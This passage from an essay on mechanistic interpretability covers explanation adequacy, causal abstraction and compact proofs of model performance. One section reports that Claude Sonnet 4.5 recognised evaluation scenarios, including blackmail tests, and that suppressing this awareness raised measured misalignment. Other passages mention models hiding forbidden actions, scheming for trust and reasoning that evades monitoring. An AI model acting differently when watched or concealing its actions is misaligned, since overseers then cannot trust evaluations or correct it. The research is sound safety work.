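In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more general case against looking for mechanisms. They regard an AI model as a complex system, like the weather or an organism, with a huge number of weakly connected parts. Scientists who study such systems usually start with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. They see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could understand.

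They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model has to leave something out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

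This is a strong argument that no short explanation can be complete, but a much weaker argument against explaining a single target behaviour. A researcher can find out that the answer "Austin" depends on Texas without explaining how the model answers questions about cooking. The point about unusual cases also applies to behavioural explanations, which ignore the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make nearly the same complaint about them. There are too many possible inputs to list, so these explanations have to leave out large regions of the input space or group together cases that may turn out differently.

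Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to study a model's internals. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity spread across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They note that models often behave much the same after whole layers are removed, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. Meteorologists similarly ignore molecules but rely on pressure, temperature and wind, which are all internal to the atmosphere. The argument therefore supports describing a model's internals coarsely. If suppressing a pattern of activity changes what the model does, that finding is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, however large the pattern is.

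### What outputs leave open

Suppose one network has memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and another adds the digits and carries. Both give the same answers, so testing them on those sums can't tell them apart. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a network has learned to add, but not to someone who only needs those sums. Testing larger numbers gives some evidence, but not proof, because a network might memorise small sums and calculate large ones.

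A question about which algorithm a network uses requires a faithful explanation, not just one that matches the network's outputs. The explanation has to identify an intermediate result, such as the carried digit when adding numbers, and interventions have to show that later steps use it. It doesn't have to mention single neurons. If the only question is whether the network carries, the explanation can cover just the main route, but the researcher should check that the network isn't using a memorised table instead.

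Questions about a single action come up after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers still look inside models even though they no longer aim to explain them fully. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents often need to know which factors in the context led the model to act as it did.

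Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can read it. Lindsey worries that this reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion to treat a model's explanations of itself as "epiphenomenal", a by-product of the process that produced the answer, therefore goes too far for this kind of reasoning. But the reasoning can still leave out the consideration that decided the answer.

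An adequate explanation of a single action identifies why the model took that action instead of the one people expected. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Neel Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security hole into monitoring code. The model might have been confused, or it might have been doing something much more worrying, and the developers would respond differently in each case. To find out which, an investigator might check whether the model represented the flaw as a security hole when it wrote the code. This requires looking for one concept in the activations rather than tracing the whole computation.

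An investigator can sometimes test a suspected cause of a model's behavior without examining its internals, by deleting a sentence from the prompt and running the model again. Nanda agrees that some of these investigations don't need internals. Internals are harder to avoid when the suspected cause is something the model inferred from the whole situation, because there is no single sentence to delete.

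The question about untested inputs requires the most mechanistic detail. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that testing alone cannot answer it, since a model has far too many possible inputs to try. They don't think the usual tools of explainable AI can answer it either. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around a single classification to show which parts of the input counted most. Other tools show people what they would have had to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that some of these methods are enough to explain particular decisions, but argue that for safety in new situations, people need to understand a network's functional organisation, meaning its relevant components and how they work together.

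Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a method that highlighted the label would have shown that CLIP relied on it but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

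The example is good, but it supports less than Kästner and Crook claim. They want explanations that capture a model's "entire functional structure", but the useful discovery about CLIP was a single fact about one type of neuron. People also learned from it what to test, and they could then confirm the weakness with pen, paper and an apple. Kästner and Crook also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people who oversee high-risk systems should understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations. Thorough behavioural testing might satisfy much of that requirement.

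Finding one weakness is much easier than showing that there are no others. Any part of the model that an explanation omits might determine its behaviour on an unfamiliar input, so guaranteeing good behaviour requires explaining nearly everything that could affect it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a record of good behaviour is especially poor evidence if the model might be scheming. A model that behaves well to win people's trust will have a good record until it has a reason to stop.

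### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Holtzman and Tan list as an advantage of prompting that language models "do not suffer from observer effects". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is a counterexample. Anthropic had tested it for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. One test used emails designed to draw the model into blackmail. According to Nanda, these evaluations measured a misalignment rate of 0%.

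The model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that it showed signs of this in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, and that it told researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening". So the perfect score might mean that the model had become better behaved, or that it had recognised the tests and acted accordingly.

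Counting the model's remarks could not show how often it recognised a test, since it might recognise one without saying so. Anthropic's next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often remarked that scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes looked like tests. Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it made no such remark, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. The company therefore left the full results out of the model's system card, according to a passage from the card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

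For Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for the recognition in the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, and how such features responded to the blackmail emails. The researchers then tried to suppress the recognition. In its simplest form, the method needs a pair of prompts that differ mainly in whether they present a situation as a test or as real. If h(test) and h(real) are the activations recorded on the two prompts, and h is the activation during an evaluation, the calculation is

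v = h(test) − h(real)

h′ = h − αv

The difference v is a direction in the model's activations that roughly represents "this is a test". *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives "The following is a fiction/real scenario" as an example of such a pair. The researchers replace h with h′ while the model works through the evaluation, and α sets how strongly they suppress the direction. Anthropic's researchers also took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list.

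With the recognition suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team, gives the new misalignment rate as roughly 8%.

Nanda admires this work but calls the method "incredibly stupid". It used one direction to represent a broad concept, and it didn't explain how the model recognised a test or how recognising one led it to refrain from blackmail. The result would still have been hard to get without access to the model's internals, so a question can require internal evidence without requiring very much of it. The researchers could have assured the model that the scenario was real, but a model that treats the scenario as fake may well treat the assurance as fake too. They could also have written more convincing scenarios, but they would still have needed a way to tell whether the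 model was treating them as real.

The 8% is a rate for scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, in a model whose activations the researchers had altered, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppressing the direction may also have affected more than the model's recognition of tests. For example, if it made the model worse at detecting suspicious emails, the model might have fallen for the trick for that reason. Suppressing unrelated directions for comparison would show whether any disturbance of the same size makes the model misbehave, but it wouldn't rule out this explanation.

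The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that the model's recognition of tests accounts for most of the improvement. He points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model did better even in parts of the assessment where it lacked the context to know it was being tested, and where it could easily have met the same situation in real use.

The experiment gave fairly good evidence that Anthropic could not take the 0% at face value, but much weaker evidence about how the model would behave once released. To predict that, researchers would have to know which cues the model uses and what it does when a real emergency looks like a test. The issue remained in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that researchers could largely tell tests from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's activations, although this distinction had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

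### Precision for a purpose

A question can be demanding in one respect and not in another. Investigating a single action by a model requires internal evidence, though the scope is very narrow. A forecast of the model's behavior on familiar inputs covers many cases and can be made without that evidence.

| Question | Adequate answer | Grain | Coverage | Precision | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
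| What will it do on familiar inputs? | a rule and an error rate | no internal parts | none | the error rate, within a stated margin | inputs like those in the sample |
| Why did training produce this? | the data or rewards that made the difference | documents or stages of training | no internal parts | the direction and rough size of the effect | models trained in a similar way |
| What algorithm does it follow? | the steps, with evidence that later ones use earlier ones | steps located in the activations | the main route and any serious rival | intermediate results as well as outputs | the whole task |
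| What drove this action? | the factor that tipped the decision | a concept or feature | the factors in dispute | whether the action changes | one episode and close variants |
| Will it behave well on untested inputs? | what controls the behaviour, and when that would fail | fine enough to reveal the failure | everything that might take over | set by the cost of failure | inputs nobody has tried |

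Precision is the hardest of these to settle. If researchers can only interpret a network at some scale of precision, as *Dmitry's Koan* claims, they need a way to choose the scale. Vaintrob considers two ways the network itself might determine the right one. Both use the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

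Vaintrob thinks a good explanation of a network would compress many circuits that have each memorised a passage into a general remark that the model knows passages of that sort. The simplest rule would be to explain everything inside the network that lowers its loss on the training text. Vaintrob rejects this because networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers the loss slightly, and nobody wants an explanation that goes through them all. A better rule would count only what lowers the loss on text the model has not seen, but this can still include memorised passages. For example, a few dozen fans may have posted the same line from an obscure story around the internet, so that it turns up in both the training text and the new text, and a circuit that has memorised the line would count.

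Vaintrob proposes that researchers choose the precision openly and see what happens when they change it. Starting from the trained weights, they would randomly sample nearby weights whose loss is worse by a chosen amount. This should first discard circuits that take a lot of information to store and contribute little, so the model would lose memorised lines before general abilities. If a proposed explanation still holds for the degraded model, it probably describes something general. Vaintrob concedes that loss may not be a very good measure of precision. It would certainly be a bad one for the Sonnet 4.5 case, because opportunities for blackmail are so rare in ordinary text that a model's behaviour in them would hardly affect the average loss.

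The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also shows why Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the koan to the choice of measure, an addition they credit to Nora Belrose. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests greatly changed how often it mentioned them, but increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. Someone who looked only at how often the model mentioned tests would be too confident that recognising them explained its good behaviour.

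Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability with climate science and public health rather than theoretical physics because they judge explanations by the interpreter's purpose. An obvious objection is that this makes adequacy subjective. If interpreters set their own standards, any explanation is adequate for someone who is easily satisfied, and researchers who disagree about whether an explanation is adequate may just want different things from it.

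They answer that the trained network has an internal structure regardless of what anyone wants from it. They call the ideal account of this structure the ur-explanation, and an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. The interpreter's purpose determines how close the match has to be, and in what respects, but whether an explanation matches that closely is a fact about the model. Similarly, bathroom scales accurate to within a kilogram are good enough for a dieter and useless to a pharmacist, though both can agree on how accurate the scales are.

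This is a good reply to the objection that any explanation would be acceptable, provided that researchers state their purpose and their measure before they see the results. It also assumes that someone can check whether the explanation matches the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness by comparing the activations an explanation predicts at each layer with the model's own. But the two-step explanation of "Austin" doesn't predict activations at any layer. To show that it is faithful, a researcher needs another way to compare its two steps with the much longer chain of causes inside the network.

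## When a simpler causal model is faithful to a network

The theory of causal abstraction treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, one detailed and one simple, and gives a condition under which the simple one is faithful to the detailed one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define what it takes for a brain or a neural network to carry out an algorithm.

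### Intervening and translating

A causal model consists of variables and functions. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its function calculates its value from the values of other variables. The two-step explanation of "Austin" has three variables: the city, the state and the capital. One function looks up the state that contains the city, and another looks up the state's capital. In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the weights determine the functions. Running a model means working through the functions in order until every variable has a value.

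A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. If the state is set to California, the state no longer depends on the city, and the model gives Sacramento even when the city is Dallas.

Comparing the two models requires two translations. The map τ (tau) turns a complete state of the network into a state of the simple model, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. If L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the simple, high-level model, then H is a causal abstraction of L when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

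τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)])

Here L[i] is the network with the intervention in place. The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention, then running the simple model with it. Both must always give the same state. A simple model that only gets the outputs right can fail this condition, because the intermediate variables must match too, even when someone intervenes on them.

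In constructive abstraction, the easiest version of the theory to picture, each variable in the simple model has its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap. A rule for each group converts its activations into a value of that group's variable in the simple model. Some network variables may belong to no group.

### Thirteen variables and seven

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

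A circuit of three XNOR gates can solve this. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The circuit has seven variables, four of which are the inputs A₁ to A₄. One gate compares A₁ with A₂ to give B₁, another compares A₃ with A₄ to give B₂, and the last compares B₁ with B₂ to give the answer, C.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs x, two layers u and v of four neurons each, and an output y. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

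u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂), v₄ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄)

y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

The inputs correspond one to one. B₁ corresponds to the pair u₁ and u₂, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to u₃ and u₄ in the same way. C is 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive. The four v neurons have no counterpart in the causal model.

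Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and take the input (1, 1, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches. Then u₁, u₂ and u₃ are 0, and u₄ is 1. In the next layer v₂ and v₄ are 1 and the others are 0, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Because y is positive, C is 0. The circuit also gives 0, because B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, and they differ. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1) neither pair matches. Here v₃ and v₄ are 1 and the others are 0, so the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98. Therefore y is 0 and C is 1, as in the circuit.

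The intervention uses the input (1, 1, 0, 1) again but forces u₁ and u₂ to 1 and 0, their values on the other input. The corresponding intervention in the circuit forces B₁ to 0 even though A₁ and A₂ are still equal. The output of both models changes to 1.

| Run | u₁ to u₄ | v₁ to v₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| input (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
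| input (1, 1, 0, 1), with u₁ and u₂ forced to 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The two weights of 0.99 have to be negative. If they were positive, y would be 1.98 in the second run, and the network would wrongly answer no. This network simplifies a larger one in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). That paper writes the same weights as −(1 − ε), where ε is a small number.

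They also show that any such simplification can be divided into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects, as happens to the v neurons. Variable merging combines several variables into one, as B₁ combines u₁ and u₂. Value merging treats different values as the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B₁ = 0, so the circuit doesn't record which input of an unequal pair was larger. They compare value merging to Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at a red target whatever its shade.

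The circuit also doesn't show that the network gets some answers right by a margin of only 0.01. This doesn't change the answers here, but an engineer planning to run the network on noisy hardware would want to know it.

The circuit is exactly faithful to the network for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for all numbers. If x₁ and x₂ differ by 0.001 while x₃ and x₄ differ by 1, neither pair matches and the output should be yes, but y is about 0.008 and the network outputs no. Someone could also force u₁ and u₂ both to 1, which no input of 0s and 1s ever does. The circuit would then treat the first pair as matching because u₁ and u₂ would be equal, but the network would treat it as a mismatch. Constructive abstraction excludes such cases by considering only values that some real input produces.

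### Swapping activity between inputs

Nobody can check every intervention on a real language model, so researchers use a version of the third run in the table, called an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity that supposedly represents some variable. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding activity with what they recorded. If the base asks about Dallas and the source about Oakland, the simple model predicts that swapping the activity that represents the state should change the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

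In trained networks, the activity is rarely confined to a tidy group of neurons. When Geiger and co-authors trained a network on the matching task, they could not find groups of neurons that fitted the XNOR circuit, but they found a fit after rotating a hidden layer, which means describing the same activity along new axes that each mix several neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps along the chosen axes have the effects that the simple model predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues with making such tests practical for large language models. The features of a sparse autoencoder are another candidate for the variables.

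The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. A score of 100% on all possible swaps would mean that the two models always agree on the output. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because swapping completely irrelevant activity can also produce matches. In the XNOR example, two random inputs have the same value of B₁ half the time, and in those cases the simple model predicts that the swap changes nothing, so irrelevant activity would still score 50%.

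Interchange intervention accuracy is one way to measure approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that any such measure requires three choices: how to compare the simpler model's result with the network's, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. An average can hide a rare but serious failure that a worst-case measure would reveal. They think the right choice depends on the situation, and that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some inputs and much less on others.

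A middling score can also mean that the simple model is missing a variable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate statements of the form "(P and Q) or R", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They looked for activity that represented the final answer, and one place in the seventh layer scored about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly every swap worked. In one group "P and Q" was false, so the answer depended only on R, and activity that tracked R alone would look like activity that tracked the answer. In the other group "P and Q" was true. The score was high within each group and low between them. This pattern, which a single score could not have shown, suggested adding "P and Q" to the simple model as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure showed that P was needed too.

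### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score doesn't mean that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to list its possible explanations. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds. These methods have different intermediate steps, so a network could use one without using the other.

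They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

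The 159 explanations are more troubling than the 45,543 because they passed an intervention test. The 45,543 only had to reproduce the network's outputs and be consistent with its activations on ordinary inputs. Many of the 159 place the same algorithm in different neurons, which is a milder disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. But Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed, and both passed.

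The tiny task may be partly why there were so many explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few distinct swaps could distinguish two rival explanations, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute up to four gates at once. The number also rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations went from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made such a count for a large language model, which has far more spare capacity than these networks but also performs far more tasks.

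Méloux and colleagues accept that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since all of them may work equally well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Having many explanations matters a lot, however, to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

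### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The rotation in distributed alignment search is a simple map: each new axis is a weighted sum of neurons. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be this simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complex, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

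The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Most of these assumptions are roughly true of language models. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute from that activity whatever the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

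Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model completes with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. With a linear map, the fit improved roughly as the model learned, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

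They also repeated the matching task from the XNOR example. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons appeared easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third, but this pattern vanished with non-linear maps. The exception was an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, which scored about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it.

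Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep their definition. They argue that even a contorted map gives a researcher real control over the network, since it specifies which changes to make to get each result. But such a map lacks explanatory value, because people nearly always want an explanation to hold for inputs they haven't tried. This is a fair defence, but it means that a claim to have found an algorithm in a network isn't worth much without information about the map.

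### Three ways to tighten the test

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps may be enough, because later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes store information in other ways, but Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

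Simple maps between a network and a causal model can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records the subject's gender, but nothing in the model reads it, so it cannot affect the output. A rotation by 45 degrees can still combine this neuron with the activity that controls the verb. Suppose g is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and n is −1 for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. Up to scale, the rotated axes are g + n and g − n. Their values are −3 and −1 for "The man next to the counter", and 1 and 3 for "The woman next to the counter". If a researcher swaps only g + n from the second sentence into the first, the new values are 1 and −1, which makes g equal to 0 and n equal to 1. The model now writes "are", so the subject's gender appears to control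 the number of the verb.

The model's ordinary output is enough to reject this example, because the model writes "The woman next to the counter is". Deleting the extra neuron would also show that it does nothing. Real models are harder to check, since their activity often separates inputs by properties that play no part in the task, and few directions are completely inert. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps to find such parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a feature must pass the intervention test to be faithful, but that passing is not enough.

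Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the non-linear map failed, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names. Testing on new sentences with the same names had not revealed this. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a more positive case, a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would cope with variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switched to Turkish lira. This kind of test is the most useful of the three because it checks for what people usually want from an explanation. It can't cover every new input, though, and a researcher has to decide which differences matter.

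Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the problem of having too many explanations by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models have equivalent interpretations, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether a model's activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, neither the variants nor the other model should be consistently more similar, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If a model's own variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

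Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between transformers with the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the methods were related. On the task with the two names, congruity was high within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family but averaged 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva relied on the same studies to decide which parts of each model they could safely alter, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Congruity also doesn't identify the method that two models share, so it helps most when someone already understands one of the models.

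### What faithfulness leaves open

Explanations with very different amounts of detail can all pass the test of causal abstraction. A network is a perfect abstraction of itself. At the other extreme, a model with two variables, the input and the output, is perfectly faithful to any network if it lists the network's output for every input, because the only interventions it covers are changes to the input. The XNOR circuit is between these extremes. Sun and Toneva measure how far an interpretation simplifies by how much the networks that implement it can differ from one another. This measure puts possible explanations on a scale, but it doesn't determine how far an explanation should simplify.

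Faithfulness alone doesn't require an explanation of "Austin" to include a variable for the state, so the researcher has to choose the simple model's variables based on the question being asked. The test can then show whether the other variables could safely be left out, which makes it an experimental check of Woodward's conditional irrelevance. The result holds only for the inputs and interventions the researcher tried, and only if the map between the simple model and the network is too simple to perform the computation itself.

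When a causal model is only approximately faithful, researchers have to decide whether to add detail to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin partly through a shortcut that the two-step model leaves out. A swap that changes only the state doesn't affect this shortcut, so the two-step model may sometimes predict the wrong answer. Adding the shortcut would make the causal model more accurate but also more complicated. Whether it is worth adding depends on how much it improves accuracy, which has to be measured.

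## Measuring what added detail buys

A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers is small enough for researchers to measure how much an added piece of explanation helps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting weights. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, has one attention head and no MLP, and gives the right answer on about 99.9% of possible inputs. They reasoned that someone who understands how such a network computes its answer should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input.

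### Proving that a network finds the largest number

They started from a short explanation. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues turn this explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number b. They also prove that, for any network of this design, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on one network therefore proves that that network's accuracy is at least b. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The bound's tightness is b divided by the true accuracy, so a perfect bound scores 1. A bound at or near zero is vacuous,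 because any network would meet it.

Two such programs require no understanding. One always returns zero, which gives a vacuous bound with a very short proof. The other runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and returns the exact accuracy after some 140 trillion operations. This brute-force approach soon becomes impossible. For a network that picks the largest of twenty numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

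Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by calculating its unexplained dimensionality, the number of separate values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof is right about the network's structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so someone would have to look up 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, about a billion values in all. A proof that separates attending from copying needs only a table of values for each part.

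| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also assume the worst about all the much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheaper check on the attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rough.

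Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Each input has simplified versions that keep its largest and last numbers and use at most one other value. If the network is right about all of these versions, it must be right about the input too. Checking only these simplified inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The same method also works for longer lists, and for twenty numbers it proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

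### Assuming the worst

Shorter proofs usually prove less, because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it doesn't examine. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number in the list. If that number is small, the parts are 5 and 0, and if it is large, they are 0 and 5. The lead is always 5, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends only on the last number can add the two parts before taking the worst case, and so guarantee 5.

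Gross and colleagues used a trick of this kind, based on their finding that some parts of the network barely vary with some of the numbers. Without the trick, the third proof in the table guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%. With it, the proof guarantees 70.2% for about the same amount of computation, which is an unusually direct measurement of how much one more fact about a mechanism can improve a proof's guarantee.

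Across all 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, though, those that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds. People use understanding to shorten a proof, and shortening it usually loosens the bound. The relationship reversed among proofs of the same kind. Several proofs treat attention as if it depended only on a number's size, and the closer this was to being true of a particular network, the higher the accuracy the researchers could prove for it. A loose bound can therefore come from an ambitious simplification as well as from a poor explanation, so it is fairest to compare proofs of similar length.

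Assuming the worst loosens a bound especially badly when errors pass through several steps. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights, each roughly a very simple table plus a little noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, they had to allow for the noise combining in the most harmful way possible. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the bound became vacuous. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why noise doesn't build up in a network. If so, even someone who understands the algorithm perfectly may be unable to write a short proof that the network follows it.

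### Proofs for rival explanations

Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used them on the case that opens *Evaluating Explanations*, where two teams gave contradictory accounts of the same network. The network receives two rearrangements of a set of objects and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. One team thought it multiplied matrices that represent the rearrangements. The other thought its neurons responded alike to whole families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

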